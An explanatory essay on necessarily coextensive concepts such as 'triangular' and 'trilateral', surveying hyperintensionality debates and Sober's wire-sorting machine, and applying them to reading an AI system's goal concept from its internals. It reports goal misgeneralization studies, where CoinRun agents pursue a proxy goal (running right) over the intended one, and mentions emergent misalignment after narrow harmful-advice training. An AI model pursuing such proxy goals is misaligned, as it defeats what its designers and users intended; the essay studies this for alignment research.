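# Necessarily coextensive but distinct concepts and the reading of AI goals

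## What it means for two concepts to agree in every possible case

Two concepts are necessarily coextensive when they apply to exactly the same things in every possible situation. "Triangular" and "trilateral" are the textbook example. The first means having three angles and the second having three sides, and no closed figure with straight sides can have one without the other. Philosophers use such pairs to ask what a concept is, and in particular whether two concepts that agree in every possible case are the same concept or can still differ in how they present the things they apply to.

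The question also arises in AI safety. Suppose an inspector examines an AI system and finds its *goal concept*, the internal representation it uses to sort outcomes into those it pursues and those it does not. She establishes that this concept picks out exactly the same outcomes as a certain human concept in every possible case. She must then decide whether to report that the system has the human concept, or only that it has some concept that always agrees with the human one. She also wants to know whether the choice matters and whether any test on the system could settle it.

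### Extension, intension and sense

The *extension* of a concept in a situation is the set of things it applies to there. On a sheet of paper with two triangles, a square and a circle, "triangular" and "trilateral" have the same extension, the set of the two triangles. If we add a third triangle, both extensions grow to include it.

The *intension* of a concept takes in all situations at once. It is the function that assigns to each possible world (a complete way things could be) the concept's extension in that world. The idea in this form goes back to the logician Rudolf Carnap. If $W$ is the set of possible worlds and $E_C(w)$ is the extension of the concept $C$ in the world $w$, then $C$ and $D$ are necessarily coextensive, or *cointensive*, when

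$$E_C(w) = E_D(w) \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

The concepts triangular and trilateral agree in every possible case. Each side of a closed figure has two ends, and each corner joins two ends, so the figure has as many corners as sides. A figure with three corners therefore has three sides, and vice versa, whatever else is true of the world.

The *sense* of a concept is the way it presents what it applies to. The term comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who also gave a test for when two sentences differ in sense. As *Hyperintensionality and Synonymy* (Hornischer, 2017) summarizes it, two sentences have the same sense if and only if nobody could rationally regard one as true but not the other. Penco (2003), following the philosopher Gareth Evans, states the half of the test that detects differences, which is that two sentences express different thoughts if someone can understand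 both and coherently believe what one expresses without believing what the other expresses. We can test two concepts by putting each into the same sentence and seeing whether a thinker can accept one result and doubt the other.

Someone could accept that a figure is triangular and doubt, briefly, that it is trilateral. This kind of doubt is easier to imagine with bigger numbers. Someone who has counted seventeen angles in a figure, but has never thought about how angles and sides go together, can still wonder how many sides it has. She has made no mistake, but she has not gone through the proof that the two numbers are equal. Frege counted cases like this as differences of sense. He wrote to Bertrand Russell in December 1902 that "2³ + 1" and "3²" have different senses, though both stand for nine and could not stand for anything else.

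(The word "rationally" has to bear a good deal of weight here. A thinker who saw every mathematical truth at a glance would never accept one member of such a pair and doubt the other. If only thinkers like that counted as rational, the test would find no difference of sense between triangular and trilateral at all.)

Carnap's function cannot capture a difference of this kind, because two concepts with the same extension in every world have the same intension. As Hornischer notes, Carnap had already observed in 1947 that necessary equivalence is not enough for two expressions to mean the same. The term now used for what is missing, *hyperintensional*, comes from Cresswell's *Hyperintensional Logic* (1975), which begins with a puzzle. It seems that a person can believe one of two logically equivalent propositions and fail to believe the other. But if a proposition is just the set of worlds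 in which it is true, logically equivalent propositions are the same proposition, and nobody can both believe and not believe it. Cresswell called contexts such as "she believes that ..." hyperintensional, meaning that they do not respect logical equivalence.

Cresswell's solution, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, shows how two things can share an intension and still differ. The sentences $p$ and "not not $p$" have the same intension because negation turns a set of worlds into its complement (all the other worlds), and doing this twice returns the original set. If we also record each sentence's parts and the order in which they combine, the second sentence gets the nested list ⟨not, ⟨not, $p$⟩⟩ and the first gets only $p$, which is a different object. Cresswell applied "believes" to the lists, whereas Lewis's account by itself would have applied it to the sets of worlds.

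Philosophers have since widened the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), it now covers sensitivity to any difference between necessarily equivalent contents, including those whose equivalence is mathematical and not purely logical. The wider use fits triangular and trilateral, since it takes geometry to show that they agree. The entry also gives the example of a 40% chance of getting a job, which is necessarily a 60% chance of not getting it. People are more likely to believe the outcome will be good when they hear the first description, so what they believe depends on more than intension. Philosophers disagree about whether this means that there are two concepts or only two ways of thinking of one.

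### Three strengths of agreement

Two concepts may agree only on a system's training data, or throughout the actual world, or in every possible world, as triangular and trilateral do. Much of the worry about AI goals concerns pairs that agree in far fewer cases than these two.

The best-known case of agreement on training data alone comes from the video game CoinRun, which generates endless new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, against a wall. So "reaches the coin" and "reaches the right-hand end" had the same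 extension on the training data, and the agent was rewarded at the same moments under either description.

Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often.

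Later work has confirmed the effect and complicated it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so much of the coin-collecting was probably accidental. The same paper describes a method for continuing to train the agent in the changed levels without reward information. After this training, the agent would turn back for a coin it had missed.

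Nobody has a general rule for which of two coinciding features a network will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and values learned in the first stage persisted after the second. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.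 These are small networks in toy mazes, with one training run per agent, so the figures should not be generalised far. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization beside a related effect in language models, where further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, produces a model that misbehaves broadly.

The stock example of two concepts that agree in the actual world comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which says that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps" alike in extension. This may not be strictly true, but suppose that every animal that ever lives has both organs or neither. Then a system built to protect creatures with hearts and a system built to protect creatures with kidneys would guard the same animals for as long as both ran. Their goals would still differ, because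 there could have been an animal with a heart and some other means of cleaning its blood. An inspector can test for the difference by describing such an animal to the system, or simulating it, and seeing how the system classifies it.

The concepts "triangular" and "trilateral" have the same extension in every possible world, so no figure we could draw, describe or simulate would be one but not the other.

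### Why the third case is the limit

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare a true goal with a *proxy goal*, such as "go to the corner" when the designers meant "go to the cheese". A training level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. All other levels are *distinguishing*, and only these can train the agent not to pursue the proxy. They prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Their remedy is an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can move it away from the corner. In their experiments, this made the failure less common but did not eliminate it.

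Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reach a more pessimistic result for the case where no such levels turn up in training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals under all the training conditions. If the two goals also diverge badly under some other condition, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal even if the feedback is correct throughout training.

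Both results require a situation in which the two goals call for different actions. Let $U_C$ give the value 1 to outcomes that fall under the concept $C$ and 0 to all others, and let $U_D$ do the same for $D$. If $C$ and $D$ are necessarily coextensive, then $U_C$ and $U_D$ give the same value to every outcome in every world. Each policy therefore has the same expected score under both functions, so in every environment the same policies are best under both. This means that no level is distinguishing, and the adversary cannot separate the two goals by moving the cheese. The fear that a goal will match ours in training and diverge from it after release does not apply, in its usual form, to such a pair.

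The inspector's question cannot be expressed in these frameworks, because they define a goal as a function from outcomes to numbers, and $U_C$ and $U_D$ are the same function. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and they leave the case of mismatched concepts to later work.

The argument requires two concepts to agree in every possible case, and sorting examples cannot establish that. An inspector who has watched a goal concept sort ten thousand figures correctly has shown agreement only on those figures, which is the CoinRun situation with a larger sample. To cover every possible case, she needs to know what the concept responds to and then have a proof, like the one that counts the ends of the sides. The argument also assumes that the concepts are applied correctly. A system that recognises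 triangles by their corners could misclassify a picture with one corner out of frame, where a system that looks for sides might not.

### Reading a goal from a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. The numbers computed for a particular input are the network's *activations*. They vary with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. *Goal reading* would mean finding a system's goal concept in these internals and stating it in human terms. An inspector would look for a pattern in the activations that is present when an outcome counts as a success for the system and absent otherwise, perhaps using a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations). She would then have to show that the network uses this pattern in choosing what to do, and put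 the pattern into words.

Langosco and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent that they had rewarded for reaching a coin. The agent had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Using 950 images from different stages of the levels, they compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which parts of the picture raised the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of it, but the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. This suggests that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, with the coin having little influence on either.

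The researchers read the critic's output rather than the activations behind it, so this was not goal reading in the strict sense. They could tell the candidates apart because they could make pictures in which the coin, the wall and rightward movement no longer went together. An inspector who finds a pattern that is present for exactly the triangular outcomes has also found one that is present for exactly the trilateral outcomes, so no further picture will help her choose between "triangular" and "trilateral".

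## Whether triangular and trilateral are one concept or two

The inspector has a choice to make only if "triangular" and "trilateral" are two concepts, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. They disagree partly because "concept" can mean either a property (a way for things to be) or a way of representing a property in thought or speech. On the modal theory, necessarily coextensive properties are one property, so being triangular and being trilateral are a single property that we can pick out by a figure's angles or by its sides. Someone who accepts this can still hold that we have two representations of that property.

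Soames (2022) gives a toy example of such a view in *Cognitive Propositions*. He imagines a tiny universe of squares, circles and triangles, each entirely red, green or yellow. "Not red" and "green or yellow" apply to the same shapes there, and Soames takes both to stand for one colour, which he calls "grellow". The colour is simple, although the predicates have parts. Soames denies that the two predicates have the same meaning, because understanding a predicate requires understanding the words in it, and these two contain different words.

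Most of the arguments concern propositions, the things that sentences express and people believe. To apply them to triangular and trilateral, we can compare the proposition that a particular figure is triangular with the proposition that it is trilateral. A *coarse* theory of content counts these as one proposition because they are true in the same possible worlds, while a *fine* theory counts them as two.

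### The argument from negation

In 2002 Cresswell argued against structured meanings of the kind he had once proposed. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had suggested a similar argument against another fine-grained theory in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in general terms. Let $C$ be the proposition that our figure is triangular and $D$ the proposition that it is trilateral.

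1. Every proposition has exactly one negation, namely the proposition that is true just when the original is false.
2. $C$ and $D$ are false in the same cases. So their negations are true in the same cases, and by step 1 they are a single proposition, $N$.
3. $C$ is true just when $N$ is false, and so is $D$. By step 1, $N$ has only one negation. So $C$ and $D$ are the same proposition.

The whole argument depends on step 1, which assumes that no two propositions can both be true just when a given proposition is false. Anyone who thinks that $C$ and $D$ differ already thinks that $N$ is a counterexample, so the argument will not persuade someone who starts from the fine view. But if "true just when $C$ is false" fails to single out the negation of $C$, they need to explain what does.

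In Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, two sentences can be true in the same worlds and still have different negations, because different states may make them false. Each sentence has some states that make it true and others that make it false, and "not" swaps them. A state counts only if all of it is relevant to the sentence. Fine's *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* (2026) uses the example "this patch is green". The patch's being red makes the sentence false in the exact sense, but its being red and round does not, because the roundness is irrelevant. This shows how negation could work if there were two propositions. To show that there are two, we would still have to decide whether a figure's having three angles and its having three sides are different states.

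### Ignorance of words and divided minds

On the coarse theory, someone who believes that a figure has seventeen angles thereby believes that it has seventeen sides. It is then hard to say what someone is wondering when they have counted the angles but still ask how many sides there are.

Stalnaker, who thinks of beliefs and desires as states that explain what an agent does, answered in 1984 that she is wondering about words. She does not realise that the sentence "it has seventeen sides" expresses something she already believes. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends this answer and states it exactly. On the coarse theory there is only one necessary truth, the set $W$ of all possible worlds, and everybody knows it. When someone called Ola seems not to know that 5,801 is prime, the proposition she fails to know is

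$$\{\,w \in W : \text{"5,801 is prime" expresses } W \text{ at } w\,\}.$$

This is an ordinary contingent proposition, because the words could have meant something else.

One objection is that mathematicians usually know what their words mean. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who wonders whether it is true understands the grammar and the words "even", "sum" and "prime" as well as anyone does, so her doubt seems to be about numbers. Soysal sketches, but does not defend, the reply that competence with mathematical words may require only a grasp of their basic rules, and that a competent speaker can still fail to see whether a given sentence follows from those rules. The reply is coherent, but it stretches "not knowing what a sentence means" to cover every case in which a proof has not yet been found.

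Stalnaker's answer also faces a technical difficulty. On the usual coarse model, a person's state of belief is a set of worlds, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. So she believes everything her beliefs entail. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of a theory expresses a necessary truth and that the rules of proof preserve this. For each theorem, these facts entail that it too expresses a necessary truth. Ola therefore knows every theorem, which is the result the answer was meant to avoid.

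Stalnaker's remedy uses an idea that David Lewis proposed in 1982 to account for people who hold contradictory beliefs. A mind can have several compartments, each with its own set of worlds, and information in one may be unavailable in another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of someone stuck on a crossword clue who cannot think of a six-letter word ending in "mt". She would say yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. On this view, deduction means bringing compartments together.

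Some ignorance is surely like that, but Soysal points out that Ola can have all the relevant axioms in mind for a single task and still not see what follows from them. Mark Jago made a related complaint that, on this model, a person who finally puts her premises together acquires all their infinitely many consequences at once. Working out the consequences is often harder than putting the premises together.

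Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that Stalnaker's strategy fails even if mathematical knowledge is about sentences and minds are divided into compartments. They do not grant that this division is extreme, because Stalnaker's followers want ordinary people to be capable of simple logic, and people with extremely divided minds would not be. Against Elga and Rayo's version, they also note that a chain of obvious steps will eventually reach a conclusion that is not obvious.

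Bjerring and Tang also report an older objection by Hartry Field. One person might believe that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with ruler and compass, and another that some flat map needs more than four colours. Neither belief is true in any world, so the coarse theory gives them the same content. But the first person may reach for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field did not think that attitudes to sentences could explain this difference, or that compartments were much more promising.

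Soysal's own remedy is to drop the assumption that people know whatever their knowledge entails. On her account, knowing a piece of mathematics requires the computational ability to access the information about sentences. This handles Ola's case and keeps possible worlds. However, as Soysal says, it also gives us as many objects of mathematical belief as there are mathematical sentences, so the difference between seventeen angles and seventeen sides returns as a difference between two sentences. As it stands, the account also requires a thinker with a language, which the CoinRun agents lacked.

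### Williamson on unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the coarse theory differently, by attacking the evidence against it. That evidence consists largely of examples in which replacing one expression with a necessarily equivalent one seems to turn a truth into a falsehood. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson holds that we judge such examples by *heuristics*, quick methods that mostly work but sometimes fail. A theory that accommodates every one of these judgements is an example of *overfitting*. A curve with enough adjustable terms will pass through all the data points, including the erroneous ones, and will therefore predict new data badly.

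One such heuristic concerns the word "because". We tend to accept "$A$ because $B$" when $B$ seems a good answer to "Why $A$?" For example, we accept that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but not that she is a female fox because she is a vixen. "Vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so on any reasonable theory the two claims have the same content. Presumably we prefer the first because "female fox" is the more familiar expression. Williamson suspects that the same thing happens with the examples that motivate fine theories, such as "the proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white", which also sounds wrong in reverse.

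*Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions* (2025) extends the attack to Fine's influential argument that Socrates is essentially Socrates but not essentially a member of the set whose only member is Socrates. The paper claims that similar arguments about the natural numbers are provably unsound.

The vixen example shows that we sometimes hear a difference where there is none, but it would take much more to show that we always do. Berto (2025) argues in *Saying the Same Thing* that countless necessarily equivalent sentences say different things, including many where the way a person represents the content makes no relevant difference to her thinking. A person can be equally sure of and equally familiar with "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular", and she will still think that only the second is about triangles, so familiarity does not explain the difference. Williamson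 has also said that his heuristics are psychological hypotheses that must be judged by psychological evidence, and several critics think the evidence goes against him, at least for his account of "if".

Fine replies that the coarse-grained theory also has an adjustable part, the set $W$ of possible worlds, which determines which propositions are necessary. Nobody calls this overfitting, because we take the facts about what is possible to determine what belongs in $W$. Fine thinks the facts also determine his own extra ingredient, a relation of exclusion between states. Williamson answers that even if the facts determine the answer, a theorist who does not know it can keep adjusting her guess, like a physicist who could always add another curled-up dimension to space. I think the outcome depends on how much the fine-grained theories end up explaining, so neither side can win by abstract argument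 alone. Williamson is right that these theories still have no agreed framework after more than thirty years.

Williamson attributes the difference in how people treat "triangular" and "trilateral" to *guises*, the forms in which a thinker represents a content. For example, "gorse" and "furze" are two names for the same shrub. From "if that is gorse, it is prickly" and "that is gorse", anyone can conclude that it is prickly. Changing the second premise to "that is furze" leaves the content of the argument the same, but a speaker who understands both words and doubts that they name the same shrub will not draw the conclusion. Guises can also be nonverbal. An animal might learn one thing about a rival by sight and another by sound, and fail to connect them. Williamson uses guises as correction terms when the simple theory of content predicts someone's reasoning wrongly.

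On this view, the network and the human have the same content, and the inspector's remaining question is under which guise the network has it. She can ask this without deciding whether guises are part of content.

### Belief, explanation and obligation

The case for fine contents begins with belief and knowledge. In *Introduction*, Jespersen and Duží state the problem as a rule of inference: if someone knows $A$, and $A$ is necessarily equivalent to $B$, then she knows $B$. This rule implies that anyone who knows one mathematical truth knows them all, though it seems harmless in other cases. Someone who knows that the Czech Republic has more breweries than Belgium, for example, probably also knows that Belgium has fewer. The problem is good evidence that there are two ways of representing a triangle, but not that there are two properties, because it concerns only what goes on in people's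 minds.

It seems that "not not $A$" is true because $A$ is true, and not the reverse. If such explanations hold whether or not anyone gives them, then necessarily equivalent facts can play different roles in the world. Elliott Sober's argument from a machine that detects angles but not sides is of this kind. "Ought" can also distinguish between necessarily equivalent claims. If you ought to call your sister, it would be odd to add that you ought to call her and be identical to yourself, though you cannot do one without the other.

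Daniel Nolan gives a geometric example of worldly difference. A regular solid has at most twenty faces. Still, it seems true that a piece of steel in the shape of a regular solid with 36 faces would have more faces than a steel dodecahedron, and false that it would have fewer. Nolan takes such claims to be about steel, not about our descriptions of it. Similarly, "If a closed figure had three angles and four sides, it would be triangular" sounds true, but it sounds false with "trilateral" in place of "triangular". On the standard theory of such conditionals, which Williamson defends, both versions are true because no possible world contains such a figure. So the argument for two properties again relies on intuitions that Williamson distrusts. Other philosophers accept the intuitions but attribute them to the nature of description and explanation, which would again give us two representations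 and leave open whether there are two properties or one.

### Lewis's structured properties and the problem of grain

Lewis is hard to place in this dispute. He explained as much as he could with possible worlds, but in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) he suggested a structured account of properties that would tell triangular and trilateral apart. Having three angles has *angle* as an ingredient, and having three sides has *side*. No angle is a side, so the ingredients differ in intension even though the wholes do not. A theorist can therefore construct two structured properties using only sets and possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some people see moves like this as partly vindicating fine theories, and others see them as helping those who want to play the distinctions down. If we accept both the structured entities and the plain intensions, the number of properties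 depends on which of them we decide to call properties.

Distinguishing concepts by their structure raises the problem of *grain*, which is how small a structural difference has to be before it no longer makes two concepts distinct. The table shows whether "triangular" and "trilateral" express one concept or two under several possible rules, and does the same for the two names for gorse.

| Rule for having the same content | triangular / trilateral | furze / gorse |
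|---|---|---|
| Agreement in every possible case | one | one |
| The same true-or-false cases and the same question answered, with questions as divisions of possible worlds | one | one |
| Carnap's intensional isomorphism, with "triangular" and "trilateral" analysed into parts | two | one |
| Carnap's intensional isomorphism, with both words taken as simple | one | one |
| No rational thinker can accept one and doubt the other | two | two |
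| The same words in the same order | two | two |

The rule about questions comes from work by Stephen Yablo, who adds a subject matter to each proposition. The subject matter of "there are ten stars" might be the question of how many stars there are, which groups possible worlds by their answer. This works well for separating claims about stars from claims about prime numbers, but "how many angles does the figure have?" and "how many sides does it have?" group the worlds in exactly the same way. A later theory by Berto and Peter Hawke treats topics as basic, so it can give the two questions different topics. However, as one critic has complained, the theory offers no guidance on when two simple sentences share a topic.

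Under Carnap's 1947 rule, two expressions match if they have the same structure and their corresponding parts have the same intension. The rule gives the answers most people would want, two concepts for triangles and one for gorse, as long as "triangular" means "three-angled" and so has a part about angles. If "triangular" is instead a simple label learned from examples, it has no such part and matches an equally simple "trilateral". So the verdict depends on whether the thinker's concept has parts, which for a network depends on how it works inside.

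Alonzo Church thought Carnap's rule was flawed and proposed several replacements, some stricter than others. Benson Mates raised a more general worry in 1952. "Chew" and "masticate" are synonyms, but some people doubt that whoever believes that someone chews also believes that he masticates. If any possible doubt is enough for a difference in content, then synonyms differ in content too. Frege's test also separates synonyms if Williamson is right that a competent speaker can wonder whether furze is gorse. A supporter of the test can accept that synonyms differ in sense or raise the standard for rational doubt. As we saw, raising it far enough also removes the difference between triangular and trilateral.

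The finest rule defeats the purpose of talking about content, because we want "it's windy and rainy" and "it's rainy and windy" to mean the same thing. Soames looks for a rule between this one and the coarse theory, and asks whether propositions might be the same whenever they are truth-functionally equivalent, meaning that a truth table shows them to agree. A truth table can't show that a figure with three angles has three sides, so this rule would separate "triangular" from "trilateral" unless the two words already stand for one property.

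Williamson has a formal argument against the strictest kind of structure. Suppose that applying an operation $O$ to a proposition $p$ gives a result from which we can recover both $O$ and $p$. Let $O_{12}$ be the operation of applying $O_1$ and then $O_2$, so that

$$O_{12}(p) = O_2(O_1(p)).$$

By our supposition, $O_{12}$ must be the same operation as $O_2$, and $p$ must be the same proposition as $O_1(p)$. But then $O_1$ never changes anything, and negating a proposition leaves it as it was. Fine avoids this by restricting the supposition to *basic* operations, which $O_{12}$ is not. Williamson replies that we have no good way to tell which operations are basic. We can define "or" from "and" and "not", and we can equally well define "and" from "or" and "not".

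There may be no single right standard for how finely to distinguish concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Lois Lane, who does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She can know that Clark is in New York without knowing that Superman is, but if Clark is there because he loves the Guggenheim, Superman is there for the same reason. "Knows" therefore separates the two claims and "because" does not. "Because" does separate "Clark loves the Guggenheim" from "it is true that Clark loves the Guggenheim", since only the second can be true *because* Clark loves the Guggenheim, while Lois knows both or neither. So neither word always draws the finer distinction. An inspector who asks whether two concepts are the same may need to say what she will use the answer for.

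### Whether "triangle" has a settled sense

Pruss (2020), in *Hyperintensional vagueness*, suggests that the human concept to which the inspector compares the network's may not be fixed. On one common account, a word is vague if there is more than one acceptable way to make it precise. Usually the choice between them affects some cases, such as whether the Pope counts as a bachelor. Pruss points out that the choice could also make no difference in any possible case, and he thinks "triangle" is like this. We could make it precise as "three-sided polygon" or as "three-angled polygon". The history of the word favours angles, but Pruss does not think etymology settles meaning.

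A reader objected in the comments that Pruss's parallel definitions of "bachelor" were all synonymous. Pruss replied that one uses the concept of a status and another does not, so a person could grasp one without the other. He added that a logic student might, through an ordinary slip, accept "no marriage of his was a valid status" and reject "no valid status of his was a marriage". This is Frege's test again, with the same difficulty about synonyms. On the modal theory, too, "triangle" can stand for only one property, so any indecision would have to be about ways of representing it.

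If Pruss is right, the word "triangle" fits a network that represents triangles by their angles and one that represents them by their sides equally well. The inspector could report a mismatch with "trilateral" but not with "triangle". (Many people can recognise a triangle before they can count to three, and their concept may involve neither angles nor sides as separate parts.) The "bachelor" example suggests that such words are common. Even after we decide about the Pope and annulled marriages, several definitions remain that agree in every case. People who state a goal in ordinary English may therefore have settled which outcomes count without having chosen one sense of the words they use.

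## Sober's machine that detects angles but not sides

In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a machine that, he argued, responds to a wire's being triangular but not to its being trilateral. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he was concerned with the properties that science tries to characterise, not the meanings of words. So he was arguing that being triangular and being trilateral themselves differ, not just our ways of representing them. If he was right, the modal theory, which counts them as one property, is false.

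### Two detectors in series

The machine sorts pieces of wire. It has two detectors, one after the other:

1. The *closure detector* takes a wire and passes it on if and only if it is a closed plane figure with straight sides.
2. The *angle detector* takes one or more wires with straight sides and passes them if and only if they have three angles between them.

The machine outputs whatever gets through both detectors, so it outputs triangles and nothing else.

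Some simple arithmetic shows why. Call a wire a *chain* if it is a single connected series of straight segments with a bend at every join. An open chain has one join fewer than it has segments, and closing the chain adds the missing join. Each join makes one angle, so

$$\text{angles} = \text{sides} - 1 + c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the chain is closed and 0 if it is open. In a closed chain the two numbers are equal, so the closed chains with three angles are exactly the closed chains with three sides. In an open chain they differ by one. An open chain of four segments has three angles, and an open chain of three segments has only two.

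A twin of Sober's machine could have a *side detector* in place of the angle detector. The side detector passes wires if and only if they have three sides between them. The table shows what each detector does when we test it on its own.

| Wire | Sides | Angles | Closure detector | Angle detector | Side detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chain of three segments | 3 | 3 | passes | passes | passes |
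| Closed chain of four segments | 4 | 4 | passes | stops | stops |
| Open chain of three segments | 3 | 2 | stops | stops | passes |
| Open chain of four segments | 4 | 3 | stops | passes | stops |
| Three separate wires, each with one bend | 6 | 3 | stops | passes | stops |

Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, uses wires like these to show that the angle detector responds to angles and not to sides. The detector passes an open chain of four segments. Closing the chain keeps the four sides but raises the number of angles from three to four, and the detector then stops it. The detector also passes three separate bent wires, although they have six sides between them.

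The angle machine and the side machine output the same wires, even though their part-detectors give different results for three of the five rows. Watching a wire go through doesn't help us tell the machines apart either, because in both the closure detector comes first and stops every open chain before it reaches the part-detector. If the closure detector came second, we would see an open chain of four segments get past the angle detector but not the side detector.

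### From a difference in causes to a difference in properties

Suppose someone feeds a triangular wire, $W$, into the angle machine and $W$ comes out the other end. Sober asked which property of $W$ caused this. His argument, with the steps that Marshall makes explicit, runs as follows.

1. The fact that $W$ is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles caused the machine to output $W$.
2. The fact that $W$ is a closed straight-sided figure with three sides did not cause the machine to output $W$.
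3. If two descriptions pick out one fact, then whatever that fact causes under one description it also causes under the other. (This is an instance of Leibniz's law, that identical things share all their properties.)
4. So these are two different facts.
5. If being triangular and being trilateral were one property, $W$'s being triangular and $W$'s being trilateral would be one fact.
6. So being triangular and being trilateral are two properties, although no possible figure has one without the other.

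The argument depends on steps 1 and 2, which I will call the angle claim and the denial of the side claim. Sober defended them with two principles about devices in series. If one device responds only to a property $P$ and the other only to $Q$, the whole machine responds to the combined property $P$-and-$Q$. If the first device responds to $P$ while the second does not respond to $R$, the machine does not respond to $P$-and-$R$, as long as neither $P$ nor $R$ implies the other. Let $P$ be "closed and straight-sided", $Q$ "has three angles" and $R$ "has three sides". Then the machine responds to being triangular and does not respond to being trilateral.

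Sober also invented a sorting toy that makes a similar point about properties that coincide only by accident. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) discusses a version in which a sieve with round holes sorts a batch of marbles. All the round marbles are red, and the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles fall through, but they do so because they are round, not because they are red. Replacing "round" with "red" in a claim about causes can therefore make a true claim false, even though the two words apply to the same marbles in the batch.

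This doesn't threaten the modal theory, because there could be a green round marble, and it would fall through. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher Sober was answering, agreed about the toy and said the verdict rested on the structure of its mechanism. The wire case has no counterpart to the green marble, since no possible wire is triangular but not trilateral, so the mechanism alone has to support the verdict.

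Sober's argument is also interesting because it is supposed to give a reason to distinguish the two facts without assuming that facts have parts in the way that sentences do. Someone who assumes they do can say straight away that the fact about angles contains angularity and the fact about sides does not. Marshall objects that facts might instead be structured like pictures, and any picture that shows $W$ as a closed straight-sided figure with three angles also shows it as having three sides.

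### When the wire has its shape

Marshall first objects that the angle claim doesn't specify a time. Suppose $W$ is in the closure detector at $t_1$, in the angle detector at $t_2$, and out of the machine at $t_3$. Its shape at $t_3$ does not affect the machine, so the claim must be about its shape at $t_1$ or $t_2$.

It fails for $t_2$. By then $W$ is already in the angle detector, which passes it because it has three angles. If $W$ is also blue, we would not say that its having three angles and being blue caused the output, because the colour is irrelevant. Marshall argues that being closed is just as irrelevant at this stage, since the angle detector would have passed an open wire with three angles.

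The argument still fails if the two times are combined. The fact that $W$ is closed at $t_1$ and has three angles at $t_2$ may well differ in what it causes from the fact that $W$ is closed at $t_1$ and has three sides at $t_2$. But these facts are not necessarily equivalent, since somebody could cut a triangle at one corner on its way between the detectors, leaving it with three sides and only two angles. The modal theory therefore already treats them as two facts.

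This leaves $t_1$, when the same wire is closed and has three angles but only its being closed has been put to the test. (A redesigned machine whose detectors act at the same moment would avoid the question of timing, but Marshall thinks that it would face the same remaining difficulties.)

### Two facts together and one combined fact

For $t_1$, Marshall distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that two facts *together* caused the output, namely that $W$ is closed and straight-sided and that $W$ has three angles. The second is that a single combined fact caused it, namely that $W$ is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles. Sober needs the second claim, because neither of the separate facts is necessarily equivalent to $W$'s being trilateral.

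Marshall accepts the claim about two facts and derives it by following the wire through the machine. Being closed and straight-sided at $t_1$ caused $W$ to be in the angle detector at $t_2$, and having three angles at $t_1$ caused $W$ to have three angles at $t_2$. These two facts at $t_2$ together caused the output at $t_3$. If causation is transitive here, as it plausibly is, the two facts at $t_1$ together caused the output.

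Marshall argues that the combined fact played no part in causing the output, because everything that led to the output went through two results, and the combined fact caused neither. It did not cause $W$ to reach the angle detector, since the number of angles was irrelevant to that, and it did not cause $W$ to have three angles at $t_2$, since being closed was irrelevant to that.

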